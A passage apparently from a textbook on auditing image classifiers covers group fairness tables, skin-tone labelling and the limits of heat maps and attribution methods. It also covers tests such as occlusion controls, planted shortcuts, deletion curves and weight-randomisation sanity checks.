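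Some thresholds depended on as few as 32 people, so chance had a strong influence on them. A heat map in the paper lists the groups by size and shows how much each group's results changed, with the largest changes in the smallest groups. Sorting a group-by-class table by size in the same way helps an auditor to see whether the extreme values are mostly in the small groups. Rafe and Das also tried a compromise that pulls each group's threshold towards the common one:

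$$q_g^{\text{new}} = w_g\, q_g + (1 - w_g)\, q, \qquad w_g = \frac{n_g}{n_g + 50}$$

Here $q_g$ is the group's own threshold and $q$ is the common one. A group of 32 people gets a weight of 0.39 for its own threshold, and a group of 355 gets 0.88. With this weighting, the difference between the best- and worst-served groups was 13.3 points, almost the same as with a single threshold.

### How images get their group labels

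Every number in a group table depends on who assigned the images to groups and how. Many audits of skin colour use the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types, from I (always burns in the sun and never tans) to VI (never burns). *Beyond Skin Tone*, by Thong, Joniak and Xiang, explains that the scale was first used to describe how white people's skin reacts to sunlight, and that types for brown and darker skin were added later. It cites evidence that patients, dermatologists and untrained annotators all make mistakes with the scale, and that annotators' own backgrounds influence which type they choose.

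Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, had three non-experts assign Fitzpatrick types to photographs of faces. The annotators rarely all agreed on whether a face was type III or type IV, so the researchers merged the two. This matters because many audits, including *Gender Shades*, divide lighter from darker skin between those two types.

The Monk Skin Tone Scale is a newer alternative with ten shades, which describes skin colour instead of the skin's reaction to sunlight. Lafargue and colleagues decided against it because so many shades make it difficult to separate groups. More shades also leave fewer images in each group, which widens the intervals.

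An auditor can also measure skin colour from the pixels. One common measure, the individual typology angle (ITA), uses lightness $L^*$, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, and $b^*$, which is higher for yellower colours:

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180°}{\pi}$$

Thong and colleagues describe a convention in which angles above 28° count as light skin, equivalent to Fitzpatrick types I to III. A face with a lightness of 62 and a $b^*$ of 20 has an angle of about 31° and counts as light. If a slightly darker photograph of the same person has a lightness of 59 and an unchanged $b^*$, the angle is about 24° and the person counts as dark. The measure is repeatable, but it depends on the photograph, including its lighting, as well as the person. Lafargue and colleagues found that the same angle could belong to several Fitzpatrick types, so results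 based on one measure cannot replace results based on the other.

Thong and colleagues suggest also measuring skin hue, from red to yellow, because people with equally light or dark skin can differ in hue. In FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs, 53% of the faces were light and red, and fewer than 5% were dark and yellow. A table that divides people only into light and dark would not show how few faces are dark and yellow.

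Labelling errors usually make groups look more alike, and they affect small groups most. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong in both group A and group B from the earlier example. Then 100 of A's 1,000 images end up in B, and 10 of B's 100 images end up in A. Group B now has 190 images, and more than half of them belong in A. Its accuracy appears to be 83% instead of 75%, and the confidence gap shrinks from 15 points to 7. An auditor should therefore check the labels of small groups by hand, even when they come from the automatic skin-type classifiers that Stothers and colleagues argue have made labelling cheap. Some of these classifiers have reported accuracies above 95%, but even a small error rate in a large group can add many wrong images to a small one.

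A correct group label does not explain why a classifier treats that group differently. Muthukumar digitally lightened the skin in photos of 177 darker-skinned women, 39 of whom the classifier had misclassified, without changing their other features. This corrected only 8 or 10 of the 39 errors, depending on the editing method. Muthukumar concludes that skin type alone has a minimal effect, and suggests that hairstyle, face shape, cosmetics or clothing may matter more. "Minimal" seems too strong, since lightening corrected about a fifth to a quarter of the errors. The edited faces also did not always look realistic. Still, most of the errors remained, so an audit should describe a gap as a difference between people with different skin types, not as an effect of skin colour.

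### Averaged maps

An auditor may also want to average the confidence-drop maps of a group's images, position by position, into a single map. The average is meaningful only if each position shows the same thing in every image. Suppose the dog is on the left in half the photographs and on the right in the other half, and hiding it lowers the confidence by 0.6. The averaged map shows a drop of 0.3 on both sides, as if the classifier relied weakly on two regions in every photograph.

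Portraits are easier to average. The Algorithmic Justice League, the organisation behind *Gender Shades*, shows an average face for each of the audit's four groups on its website, which works because the benchmark's photographs have similar poses. Before averaging confidence maps of faces, an auditor should rotate, move and resize each photograph so that the eyes are always in the same place, and then make the map from the aligned photograph. Aligning the eyes does not align the noses and mouths of differently shaped faces, so a difference between two groups' maps may come from face shape.

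Even with perfect alignment, an averaged map can obscure a shortcut that occurs in only a few images. If 1 photograph in 20 has a date stamp in the corner, and hiding the stamp lowers the confidence by 0.37, the average drop there is only about 0.02. A map of the share of images with a drop above 0.2 would show 5% in that corner and 0% in the surrounding background, which is much easier to notice.

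For photographs that cannot be aligned, the auditor can average over parts of the object instead of places in the image. With photographs of dogs, for example, the auditor marks the head, body and background in each one, hides each part in turn, and records the drop in confidence. The averages go in a table with a row for each group and a column for each part. If the groups have different starting confidences, the auditor should measure the drops in log-odds, since confidence saturates near 1.

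### The columns of a group table

A group table needs a row for each group and the columns listed below. The example entries are for group B, with a threshold of 0.7. The column for images without an answer is important because systems can fail before they classify anything. In Muthukumar's study, the face-detection software missed 16.5% of the darker-skinned women and 8.4% of the lighter-skinned women, and the accuracy figures exclude those women.

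| Column | Example entry for group B |
|---|---|
| Group, and how the images got their labels | Fitzpatrick types IV to VI, majority vote of three annotators |
| Number of images and of people | 100 images of 100 people |
| Images without an answer | 12 more, in which the software found no face |
| Images in each class | 58 women, 42 men |
| Accuracy, with its interval | 75% (66.5% to 83.5%) |
| Mean confidence, and which class it is for | 0.90, top class |
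| Confidence gap, with its interval | +15 points (+6.5 to +23.5) |
| ECE, with the bins used | 0.15, two bins divided at 0.7 |
| Share of answers above the threshold | 92% |
| Accuracy of the answers above the threshold | 76% (70 of 92) |

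## Why a heat map is not the model's reasoning

Auditors and developers often present a heat map as the reason for a classifier's answer. Suppose a confidence-drop map has its darkest colour on a dog's head. A reader can get from there to a conclusion about the classifier's reasoning in a few small steps:

1. The map marks the dog's head.
2. The classifier therefore used the head.
3. It used what a person sees there, such as the eyes, muzzle and ears.
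4. It answered "dog" because the animal has a dog's face.
5. It will recognise other dogs in the same way.

Anyone can check the first statement by looking at the map. The others need evidence that the map does not contain.

### Whether the classifier used the region

In an audit, saying that a classifier "used" a region can only mean that its output depends on that region. An occlusion map comes close to measuring this dependence, provided that the class score drops because the region is hidden and not because of the fill that covers it. Grad-CAM does not change the region, so the auditor needs separate evidence that its map shows the regions the output depends on.

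Concluding that the classifier did not use an unmarked region is even riskier, because one part of the evidence can substitute for another, as in the photograph of two dogs. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a confidence of 0.92 if the animal's face or tail is visible, and 0.10 if neither is. Hiding either part alone leaves the confidence at 0.92, so the confidence-drop map is blank, although hiding both would lower the confidence by 0.82.

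A different classifier might need the face and the tail together, and another might add a share of confidence for each. All of them give the unaltered photograph 0.92:

| Visible parts | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed | Each part adds a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face and tail | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Face only | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Tail only | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
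| Drop when the auditor hides the face | 0 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The map for the classifier that needs both parts is also easy to misread. The face alone gives a confidence of only 0.10, but the map shows a drop of 0.82 at the face, so a reader may think that the face is strong evidence for "dog".

Hiding the parts in pairs would distinguish these classifiers, but the number of runs grows quickly. A grid of 16 cells has 120 pairs, and a 32-pixel patch moved in 16-pixel steps has 169 positions, which make 14,196 pairs. Pairs are also not enough if a photograph contains three copies of the evidence. Outlining a few parts by hand and hiding every combination takes fewer runs, only 16 for four parts.

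SHAP, a widely used attribution method, also accounts for combinations of parts. It gives each part its average contribution over all the orders in which the parts could appear. For the classifier that accepts either part, the face adds 0.82 if it appears first and nothing if it appears second, so its value is 0.41. For the classifier that needs both, the face adds nothing first and 0.82 second, which again averages 0.41. The face also gets 0.41 for the classifier that adds a share for each part. SHAP therefore produces the same map, with both the face and tail marked, for three classifiers that behave differently.

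### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about this loss of information for attribution methods that are complete and linear. These methods include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a comparison image to the real one.

A method is complete if its values $\phi_j$ for all the features add up to the difference between the model's output on the image $x$ and its average output on a set of comparison images $X$, called the baseline:

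$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

In the example with the face and tail, 0.41 + 0.41 equals 0.92 − 0.10. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, the value it assigns to a feature depends only on that feature's function.

Imagine a user who wants to know whether the output rises or falls when one feature, such as the brightness of a pixel, increases slightly. The user sees only the attribution. Specificity is the probability of concluding "rises" when the output does rise, and sensitivity is the probability of concluding "falls" when it does fall, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that for any rule the user might follow:

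$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule guarantees a better result than guessing. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small range of interest, and that the models considered include functions made of straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

The proof keeps the model unchanged near the value of interest and changes it elsewhere to produce the desired attribution. For example, suppose an image has a single pixel with a brightness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the baseline is a black image. Because the pixel is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the model's confidence at 0.5 minus its confidence at 0.

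| Classifier | Confidence at 0 | At 0.45 | At 0.5 | At 0.55 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Pixels A and B have the same attribution, but a slight change in brightness affects the classifier's confidence only for B. Pixels A and C respond identically to small brightness changes around 0.5, yet their attributions differ. So an attribution of zero does not mean that the classifier ignores a pixel, and a positive attribution does not mean that making the pixel brighter would raise the confidence.

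A worst-case theorem might have little to do with the networks people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of three collections of small images, took 20 test images for each, and sampled individual pixels. They then used the attributions to predict whether changing a pixel by up to 10% of its range would raise the output, or whether it would have an unusually large effect. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, and simpler methods such as plain gradients and LIME all did about as well as guessing. On tables of numbers, such as credit records, the simpler methods sometimes did much better.

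These results are less damaging to audit maps than they sound. They concern a slight change to one pixel, while an audit checks whether a classifier depends on something as large as a stamp 32 pixels wide. The theorem also doesn't cover occlusion maps, because their drops do not have to add up to a particular total. Plain gradients are not complete either, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient can perfectly identify the effect of changing a single feature if the change is small enough.

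The theorem shows that when an attribution method satisfies completeness and linearity, its values do not guarantee correct conclusions about how the model behaves near the input. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) misreads the theorem as proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

Bilodeau and colleagues assume a fairly rich class of models, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores for each feature fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead, which in the dog example would mean one score for the face and tail together. This solves the problem of the blank map only if someone, or some procedure, finds the right groups.

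### Where the evidence is and what it is

Even if the drop in confidence at the dog's head is real and persists with a different fill, the auditor doesn't know which property of the head mattered. A grey square removes the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur, the colour of the eyes and the lighting at once. On a human face, it removes skin tone together with hairstyle, make-up and expression, so an auditor who finds large drops there cannot conclude that the classifier responds to skin tone.

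Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, compares two maps of the same dog photograph, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same. She argues that knowing which part of an image a network uses does not tell the user how it uses that part. She also criticises showing a map only for the correct class, since nobody would then notice that the map for a wrong class was identical.

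The example uses one image and one kind of map, based on a network's attention values. Other maps differ between classes, as the occlusion maps of Laika did for poodles and terriers. But two different maps would still show only two locations in the image.

To find out which property of a region matters, the auditor has to change one property and keep the others. Suppose hiding the head lowers the confidence in "dog" from 0.92 to 0.35. Turning the head grey leaves it at 0.90, and cutting the head into small tiles and shuffling them leaves it at 0.86. Smoothing away the fur while keeping the outline lowers it to 0.45. The classifier then seems to depend more on fur texture than on colour or shape, and it might well answer "dog" for a fur coat. These edits can mislead for the same reasons as occlusion. Shuffled tiles have edges that no real dog has, and if colour and texture are each enough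 for the classifier to answer "dog", changing only one has no effect. Muthukumar's experiment with lightened skin also changed one property and kept the others.

Some cues are spread across the whole image. If one hospital's scanner gives all its X-rays a slight tint, hiding any one patch leaves the tint everywhere else. The occlusion map may then reveal no problem even though the tint determines the classifier's answer.

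Even an auditor who knew which part of an image mattered, and which property of that part the classifier used, would not know how the classifier calculated its answer. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats an attribution map as a summary of many routes through a network, from the output back to the pixels. It compares a trained network with copies in which random values replace the learned weights. The maps could look alike even when the distributions of routes behind them were clearly different. A map adds up the routes that end at each pixel, so different sets of routes can give the same total.

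### Why this class and not another

People usually want to know why a classifier chose one answer instead of another. A map of the confidence in "dog" does not distinguish between the alternatives. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph the class scores in the first row of this table, and the auditor then hides the body or the ears:

| | Dog | Wolf | Cat | Confidence in "dog" | Dog's lead over wolf | Dog's lead over cat |
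|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.79 | 2 | 2 |
| Body hidden | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.47 | 2 | 0 |
| Ears hidden | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.47 | 0 | 2 |

The map for "dog" has the same colour at the body and the ears because both show a 0.32 drop in confidence. But the body only separates the dog from a cat, and the ears only separate it from a wolf. A map of the lead of "dog" over "wolf" would be blank at the body and dark at the ears. An auditor can make this map from the same runs if the service returns unrounded softmax confidences for every class.

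In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) sort the questions a heat map can answer by whether they name an alternative, as in "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", and whether they concern a single class or a group, as in "Why dog?" For a photograph of a sports car, they use versions of Grad-CAM to make separate maps for "Why sports car?", "Why sports car and not a convertible?" and "Why sports car and not other cars?"

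Whether a map tracks one class or a group of classes matters with lists as detailed as ImageNet's. In the first photograph of Laika, GoogLeNet gave "miniature poodle" 0.23 and "toy poodle" 0.17. If hiding a patch moved 0.10 from "miniature poodle" to "toy poodle", the map for "miniature poodle" would show a drop of 0.10, but a map of the two confidences added together would show no change. The first map would mislead someone who wanted to know why the classifier detected a poodle.

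To score maps for each kind of question, Elisha and colleagues blacked out the most important 10% of the pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and tracked the model's confidence in the classes involved. The maps scored much higher on questions about whole groups than on questions that set one class against the rest of its group. They inferred that fine distinctions are harder to explain, but they scored the two kinds of question with different formulas, so the comparison is only suggestive. They did not test whether stating the question helped people understand the maps, which is the main practical reason to state it.

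### Maps that look right

Readers may trust a heat map because it neatly covers the dog in a photo, even if it does not accurately show what changes the classifier's output. Developers can also make maps look more plausible without making them more accurate in this respect.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) studied explanation-guided training, in which developers train a classifier to produce maps that agree with regions marked by people. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and planted shortcuts. Depending on the set, a coloured square in the corner, the background or a tint over the whole image matched the type of clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They then tested the classifiers on images where the shortcut was random, so that relying on it no longer helped.

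Two of the training methods targeted the map directly, one by penalising importance outside the clothing and the other by rewarding a map shaped like the clothing. The share of the map's total importance that fell on the clothing rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy with the random shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points on average. A third method instead trained the classifier on extra copies of the images that showed only the clothing. Training that changed the images in this way raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, but improved the look of the maps less.

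A network can learn to produce better-looking maps while still basing its answers on much the same things. The improvement was clearest in gradient-based maps, which the training had targeted, and weaker in occlusion, LIME and SHAP maps. An auditor should ask whether the developer trained the classifier on its own maps and, if so, prefer a different kind of map from the one used in training.

The study also found the opposite case, in which a network without guidance relied on the coloured square and could have very faithful maps because they marked the square. Such a map looks wrong to a person, but it's what an auditor hopes to find. A faithful map doesn't mean the classifier behaves well, either. With backgrounds that matched the label 95% of the time, training on the clothing alone made the classifier more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but the faithfulness scores of all six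 kinds of map fell. The images were small and artificial, and the main results come from one ResNet, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to medical images or faces. The mismatch between how a map looks and how the classifier behaves probably does carry over, since nothing in the training forces the two to change together.

Claims about reasoning often rest partly on plausibility. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) presents a heat-map method for vision-language models as a way to "trace reasoning dynamics". One of its main results is that its maps match records of human attention better than earlier methods do, with a rank correlation over 46% higher, which is a measure of plausibility. The paper also reports better faithfulness, which is the relevant evidence about the model itself.

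### Whether the finding carries over

To claim that a classifier generally relies on dogs' heads, an auditor needs a random sample of the photographs it will be used on. Even a random sample can miss exceptions. If the auditor hides the date stamp in 60 randomly chosen photographs and the classifier's confidence never drops by more than 0.2, such drops could still occur in about 5% of all photographs, because a sample of 60 would then miss them all about one time in twenty.

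The sample must also come from the right source. In Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments, stronger shortcuts made the unguided networks more accurate on test images with the same shortcut, and less accurate when the shortcut was random. A claim that held for every image in the first test would have failed in the second.

A vendor may also retrain the classifier. If dogs' faces and tails always appear together in the training images, one training run may produce a classifier that relies on the face and the next run one that relies on the tail. Caraker and colleagues prove that when features are strongly correlated, no importance ranking can at once match the individual model, stay the same after retraining, and rank every feature. Of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way. Their evidence is mostly about tabular data and overall rankings, not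 maps of single images, so it doesn't show how often image classifiers have this problem. It is still a good reason to remake the maps after every update.

One recommendation is to average the importance values of at least 25 retrained models and report a tie when two features cannot be separated. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but an audit usually concerns the one copy in use, which may depend entirely on the tail.

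### What an occlusion value establishes

The statement "hiding this patch with grey lowered the confidence in 'dog' from 0.92 to 0.35" accurately reports an intervention that anyone with the same classifier, photograph and fill can repeat. Rudin argues that an explanation can never match a model completely, because it would then be the model. She is criticising the use of a second model to imitate the first, as in LIME, whereas an occlusion value is the classifier's own output on an altered image. She suggests calling most so-called explanations "summaries of predictions", which is a good name for a confidence map.

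Bilodeau and colleagues also end by recommending direct questions to the model. To find out whether a feature matters, the auditor tries $n$ random values for it within a range $\delta$ and watches for a change in the output of at least $\varepsilon$. If the output can change by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the feature, the test never raises a false alarm, and its chance of detecting a real effect is:

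$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, $\delta$ = 0.05 and $L$ = 1, five tries detect an effect 92% of the time. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features. For a watermark of ten pixels and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%. Covering the watermark with grey takes one run. If the confidence changes, the classifier's output depends on those pixels, but if it does not, another replacement might still have had an effect.

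Other maps can also be reliable for particular purposes. Gradients describe the effect of very small changes, and *Playing the Network Backward* cites work that used attributions to find and correct shortcuts in image classifiers. The evidence supports these specific uses, but it does not show that either method reveals reasoning in general.

For the photograph of the dog with the date stamp, where hiding the head lowered the confidence by 0.57 and hiding the stamp lowered it by 0.37, the occlusion values support some claims and not others:

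| Claim | Do the values support it? |
|---|---|
| Hiding the head with this fill lowers the confidence in "dog" by 0.57 | Yes, this is the measurement |
| A system with a threshold of 0.5 would not accept "dog" with the head hidden | Yes, because 0.35 remains |
| The classifier depends on something at the head | Yes, if a very different fill gives a similar drop |
| The classifier depends on something in the corner with the stamp | Yes, on the same condition |
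| The classifier uses the shape of the head | No, the auditor must change the shape and keep the rest |
| The classifier ignores the tail | No, the auditor must also hide the tail together with other parts |
| The head is why the answer was "dog" and not "wolf" | No, the auditor needs the confidences in "wolf" from the same runs |
| The classifier relies on heads in other photographs | No, the auditor needs a random sample of photographs |

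The finding about the stamp is more useful to an auditor than the larger drop at the head. A head contains both good and bad reasons to answer "dog", and the map does not distinguish between them. The corner contains only the stamp and some background, so the classifier should not depend on anything there.

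## Testing a reading before it is reported

In the photograph of the dog with a date stamp, hiding the stamp with a grey square lowered the confidence in "dog" from 0.92 to 0.55. The classifier seems to be using the stamp as a shortcut, but this is one test on one photograph. The grey fill, the patch size or something peculiar to that photograph could also have caused the drop, and an auditor can check each of these with extra runs of the classifier.

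### From the date stamp to a finding

The auditor should begin by writing the suspicion as a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "a date stamp in the corner raises the confidence in 'dog'". The next step is to cover the stamp in other ways, and to cover an empty corner in the same ways for comparison. Suppose the confidences in "dog" are:

| What covers the corner | Corner with the stamp | Empty corner, bottom left |
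|---|---|---|
| Grey square | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Grey square, half as wide | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Blur | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| The same corner of an unstamped photograph | 0.57 | 0.91 |

The drop persists when the patch size changes and across three very different fills. Covering the empty corner has almost no effect, so a square in a corner is not enough to cause the drop. The drop is smaller with blur, but a blurred stamp leaves an orange smear that the classifier may still recognise, so this isn't evidence against the suspicion.

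The auditor should also compare the map with trivial controls made without using the model, usually random noise, a blob in the centre of the image and the output of an edge detector. Random noise would pick out cells of the dog photograph that lower the confidence by about 0.10 on average when hidden, whereas hiding the stamp lowers it by 0.37. A centred blob would rank the stamp's corner last. An edge map might mark the stamp, since printed digits have sharp outlines, but it would also mark a fence behind the dog that has no effect on the classifier.

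A patch over the stamp also hides the grass beneath it, so the auditor next edits the stamp itself. The auditor erases only the digits, fills the gaps with neighbouring grass and records the confidence, then pastes the stamp into photographs of cats and horses. If the confidence in "dog" rises from 0.04 to 0.33 on a photograph of a cat, the stamp counts towards "dog" even with no dog in the picture. The pasting test also needs a dummy edit, such as a row of orange symbols of the same size. If the symbols have the same effect as the date, the classifier is responding to orange marks rather than to dates.

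The tests so far cover only a few photographs. To support a general claim, the auditor draws a random sample before looking at any maps and decides in advance what to count. Suppose the auditor draws 200 stamped photographs of dogs, and erasing the stamp pushes the confidence below the system's threshold of 0.5 in 62 of them. That is 31%, with a 95% interval of about 25% to 37%. If the auditor had picked the 200 photographs with the most striking maps, the percentage would not generalise to other stamped photographs. If a few cameras took most of the photographs, the auditor should compute the interval by resampling cameras instead of individual photographs.

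The last step is to compare accuracy with and without the stamp on the same photographs. Let $b$ be the number that the classifier gets right with the stamp and wrong without it, and $c$ the number that change the other way. The loss of accuracy over $n$ photographs, with its approximate 95% interval, is:

$$\frac{b - c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b - c)^2}{n}}$$

If 30 of the 200 photographs go from right to wrong and 4 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 13 percentage points, give or take 5.4. The classifier still answers "dog" for many of the 62 photographs whose "dog" confidence fell below 0.5, because no other class scores higher. A shortcut can also change confidence without changing any answers, so the auditor should report both the loss in accuracy and the number of photographs that fell below 0.5.

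### Planting a shortcut on purpose

A tester does not know in advance whether a vendor's classifier uses date stamps. To check whether a type of map can reveal shortcuts, the tester can train a classifier with a known shortcut, as Dembinsky and colleagues did with coloured squares. Birchfield (2026) describes a simpler version in *Introduction to Computer Vision*. One network learned to tell cats from automobiles using 300 small photographs of each. A second learned from the same photographs, but with a white 5-by-5-pixel marker in the top left corner of every automobile photograph.

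Birchfield then measured accuracy on test images with and without the marker, and counted how often the highest point of each heat map fell inside the marker's 25 pixels:

| | Network trained without the marker | Network trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 86.5% | 63.0% |
| Accuracy on marked images | 83.5% | 98.0% |
| Saliency peak in the marker's place, marked images | 0% | 96% |
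| Grad-CAM peak in the marker's place, marked images | 0% | 100% |
| Saliency peak in the marker's place, clean images | Not given | 56% |
| Grad-CAM peak in the marker's place, clean images | Not given | 92% |

Both kinds of map showed the shortcut on marked images. An auditor who looked only at accuracy on marked images would have preferred the second network.

The last two rows are harder to interpret. Clean images have nothing in the corner, yet Grad-CAM's peak fell there 92% of the time. Birchfield counts this in Grad-CAM's favour, since it reveals the shortcut even when the marker is absent. But it could mislead an auditor examining a single photograph, because a hot spot on an empty corner doesn't show that anything visible there influenced the answer.

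The peak at the empty corner has several possible explanations. The network may treat the empty corner as evidence for "cat", because every automobile in training had a marker. The 63% accuracy on clean images fits this, since a network that answered "cat" to every unmarked image would get 50% if half the test images were cats. A gradient also measures the effect of a tiny change, and brightening that corner might raise the "automobile" score whether or not a marker is there. Finally, the peak may come from the way the map is made. The first network's 0% on marked images counts against a general preference for corners, but the missing figures for clean images would have been a better comparison.

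An occlusion map may not show whether a classifier is affected by the absence of a marker in the corner of an image. Covering the empty corner with more background leaves it empty, so the confidence stays the same even if the missing marker matters. A white or pale grey patch could itself act as a marker. The direct test is to paste the marker, a white square, into clean images and see whether the answers change. If they do, the auditor can write that the classifier responds to a white square in that corner, but not that it used the corner in a photograph without one.

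These figures come from one small experiment and have no uncertainty intervals. Birchfield says in the preface that an AI model wrote the book. The code is public, so anyone relying on the figures can rerun it. A bright square in a fixed place is about the easiest shortcut for a map to find, and a map that finds it may still miss a faint tint over the whole image. Planting a shortcut also requires retraining, so the result applies to the kind of map and not to the vendor's classifier. An auditor without access to training could ask the vendor to run the test.

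### Removing pixels in order of importance

A deletion curve tests whether a map ranks places correctly. The auditor removes the pixels that the map marks as most important, then the next most important, and records the confidence after each step. An insertion curve starts with an empty image and adds pixels in the same order. If $x_{-t}$ is the image without the top fraction $t$ of its pixels, and $x_{+t}$ contains only that fraction, the usual summaries are the areas under the two curves:

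$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 f_c(x_{-t})\,dt, \qquad \text{Insertion} = \int_0^1 f_c(x_{+t})\,dt$$

A good map gives a low deletion area, because the confidence falls early, and a high insertion area. Suppose the confidence starts at 0.92 and falls to 0.20, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.08 after the auditor removes 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pixels in the map's order. With a random order, it falls to 0.70, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.08. Joining the points with straight lines gives a deletion area of 0.22 for the map and 0.44 for the random order. The map's area means little without the random one for comparison, since a classifier with a low starting confidence gets a low area from any map.

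Jia and colleagues made this comparison in their audit of classifiers for silicon wafers. The images belong to nine classes, eight kinds of defect pattern and one for wafers without any. They paired each of four networks with the kind of map that suits its design. For three networks this was Grad-CAM. For the vision transformer it was attention rollout, which combines the network's attention values across all its layers. They also made RISE maps for all four. These are the deletion areas when they replaced removed pixels with zero:

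| Network | Its usual map | Usual map | Random order | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet | Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 |
| Swin | Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 |
| Vision transformer | Attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 |

For the ResNet and the DenseNet, both convolutional networks, removing pixels in the order the Grad-CAM map ranked them worked no better than removing them at random. It worked only slightly better for Swin, a transformer that keeps a grid of positions like a convolutional network. The RISE column shows that all four classifiers depended on particular places, so Grad-CAM had missed them. The ResNet's maps had nearly the same red blob in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect. When a map was laid over its wafer, the blob seemed to vary with the class because the wafer showed through.

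Jia and colleagues checked for some common coding errors, such as zero gradients or the wrong class, and found none. They also applied Grad-CAM to the vision transformer, which raised its deletion area from 0.22 to 0.49, so the advantage came from the map rather than the network. An auditor can detect a map that highlights the same area in every image, with little computation, by using one image's map to delete pixels from another. If the confidence falls just as fast, the map contains nothing specific to its own image.

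The deletion test also has weaknesses. Removing many pixels produces images unlike any in training, and the choice of fill affects the result here too, since filling with blur reversed the order of the ResNet and the vision transformer. RISE also has an advantage in this table because it darkens regions to zero when making its maps, and the test removes pixels the same way.

Jia and colleagues got different results when they repeated the audit on photographs of manufactured products, with classifiers that answered "good" or "defective". For the ResNet, the deletion area was 0.41 for Grad-CAM and 0.89 for RISE. Jia and colleagues suspect that the networks, which were pretrained on ImageNet, represent images in different ways. Another possible reason is that a half-darkened product always looks defective, in which case the random masks would give RISE no useful information. This part used only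 one trained copy of each network, but it does at least show that an auditor can't choose a kind of map just because it did best on someone else's images.

### Replacing the weights with random ones

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test for maps made from a network's internals. A network's weights hold what it has learned, so a map that explains the network should change when the weights change. They replaced the weights with random values, either layer by layer until nothing of the training remained or in a single layer only, and compared each new map with the original. A companion test trains the network on images with shuffled labels and makes the same comparison.

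Some popular methods did badly on these tests. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation (a variant of gradient saliency) and its combination with Grad-CAM among the methods whose maps did not depend on the network's weights. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods in the original study fully passed both tests. A map can fail and still look right. An edge detector, for example, outlines a dog neatly whatever the network has learned.

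The test looked less decisive after *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that its result depends on the images. If a picture contains one object on an empty background, a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of that object, because there is nothing else to mark. The study therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which decided the label. Guided backpropagation marked the deciding object, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network, so it passed. Plain gradients also passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

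The result also depends on how the maps are compared. "Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?" points out that some similarity measures separated the maps before and after randomisation even though the two looked alike. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applied the test to a new kind of transformer, found more similarity with one correlation measure than with another. It nevertheless concludes from the low similarity that the marked regions "are indeed what the model sees". That conclusion goes too far, because a map of fresh random noise would also change completely after randomisation and pass with a perfect score. Passing shows only that the weights have some influence, though failing is a good reason to reject a map as long as the images contain more than one thing to mark.

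The test adds little for occlusion maps, which consist of the classifier's own outputs and change whenever those do. It also requires the weights, so an auditor with black-box access would have to ask the vendor to run it.

### A detector that learned the file format

The tests so far assume that the auditor knows what to suspect. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, describe a shortcut that covered the whole image and that a careful accuracy check missed. Online marketplaces approve refunds based on photographs in customer reviews, and anyone can now fake one. The researchers trained a detector to tell real review photographs from AI-generated ones, then tested whether a heat map could justify its answer to a moderator.

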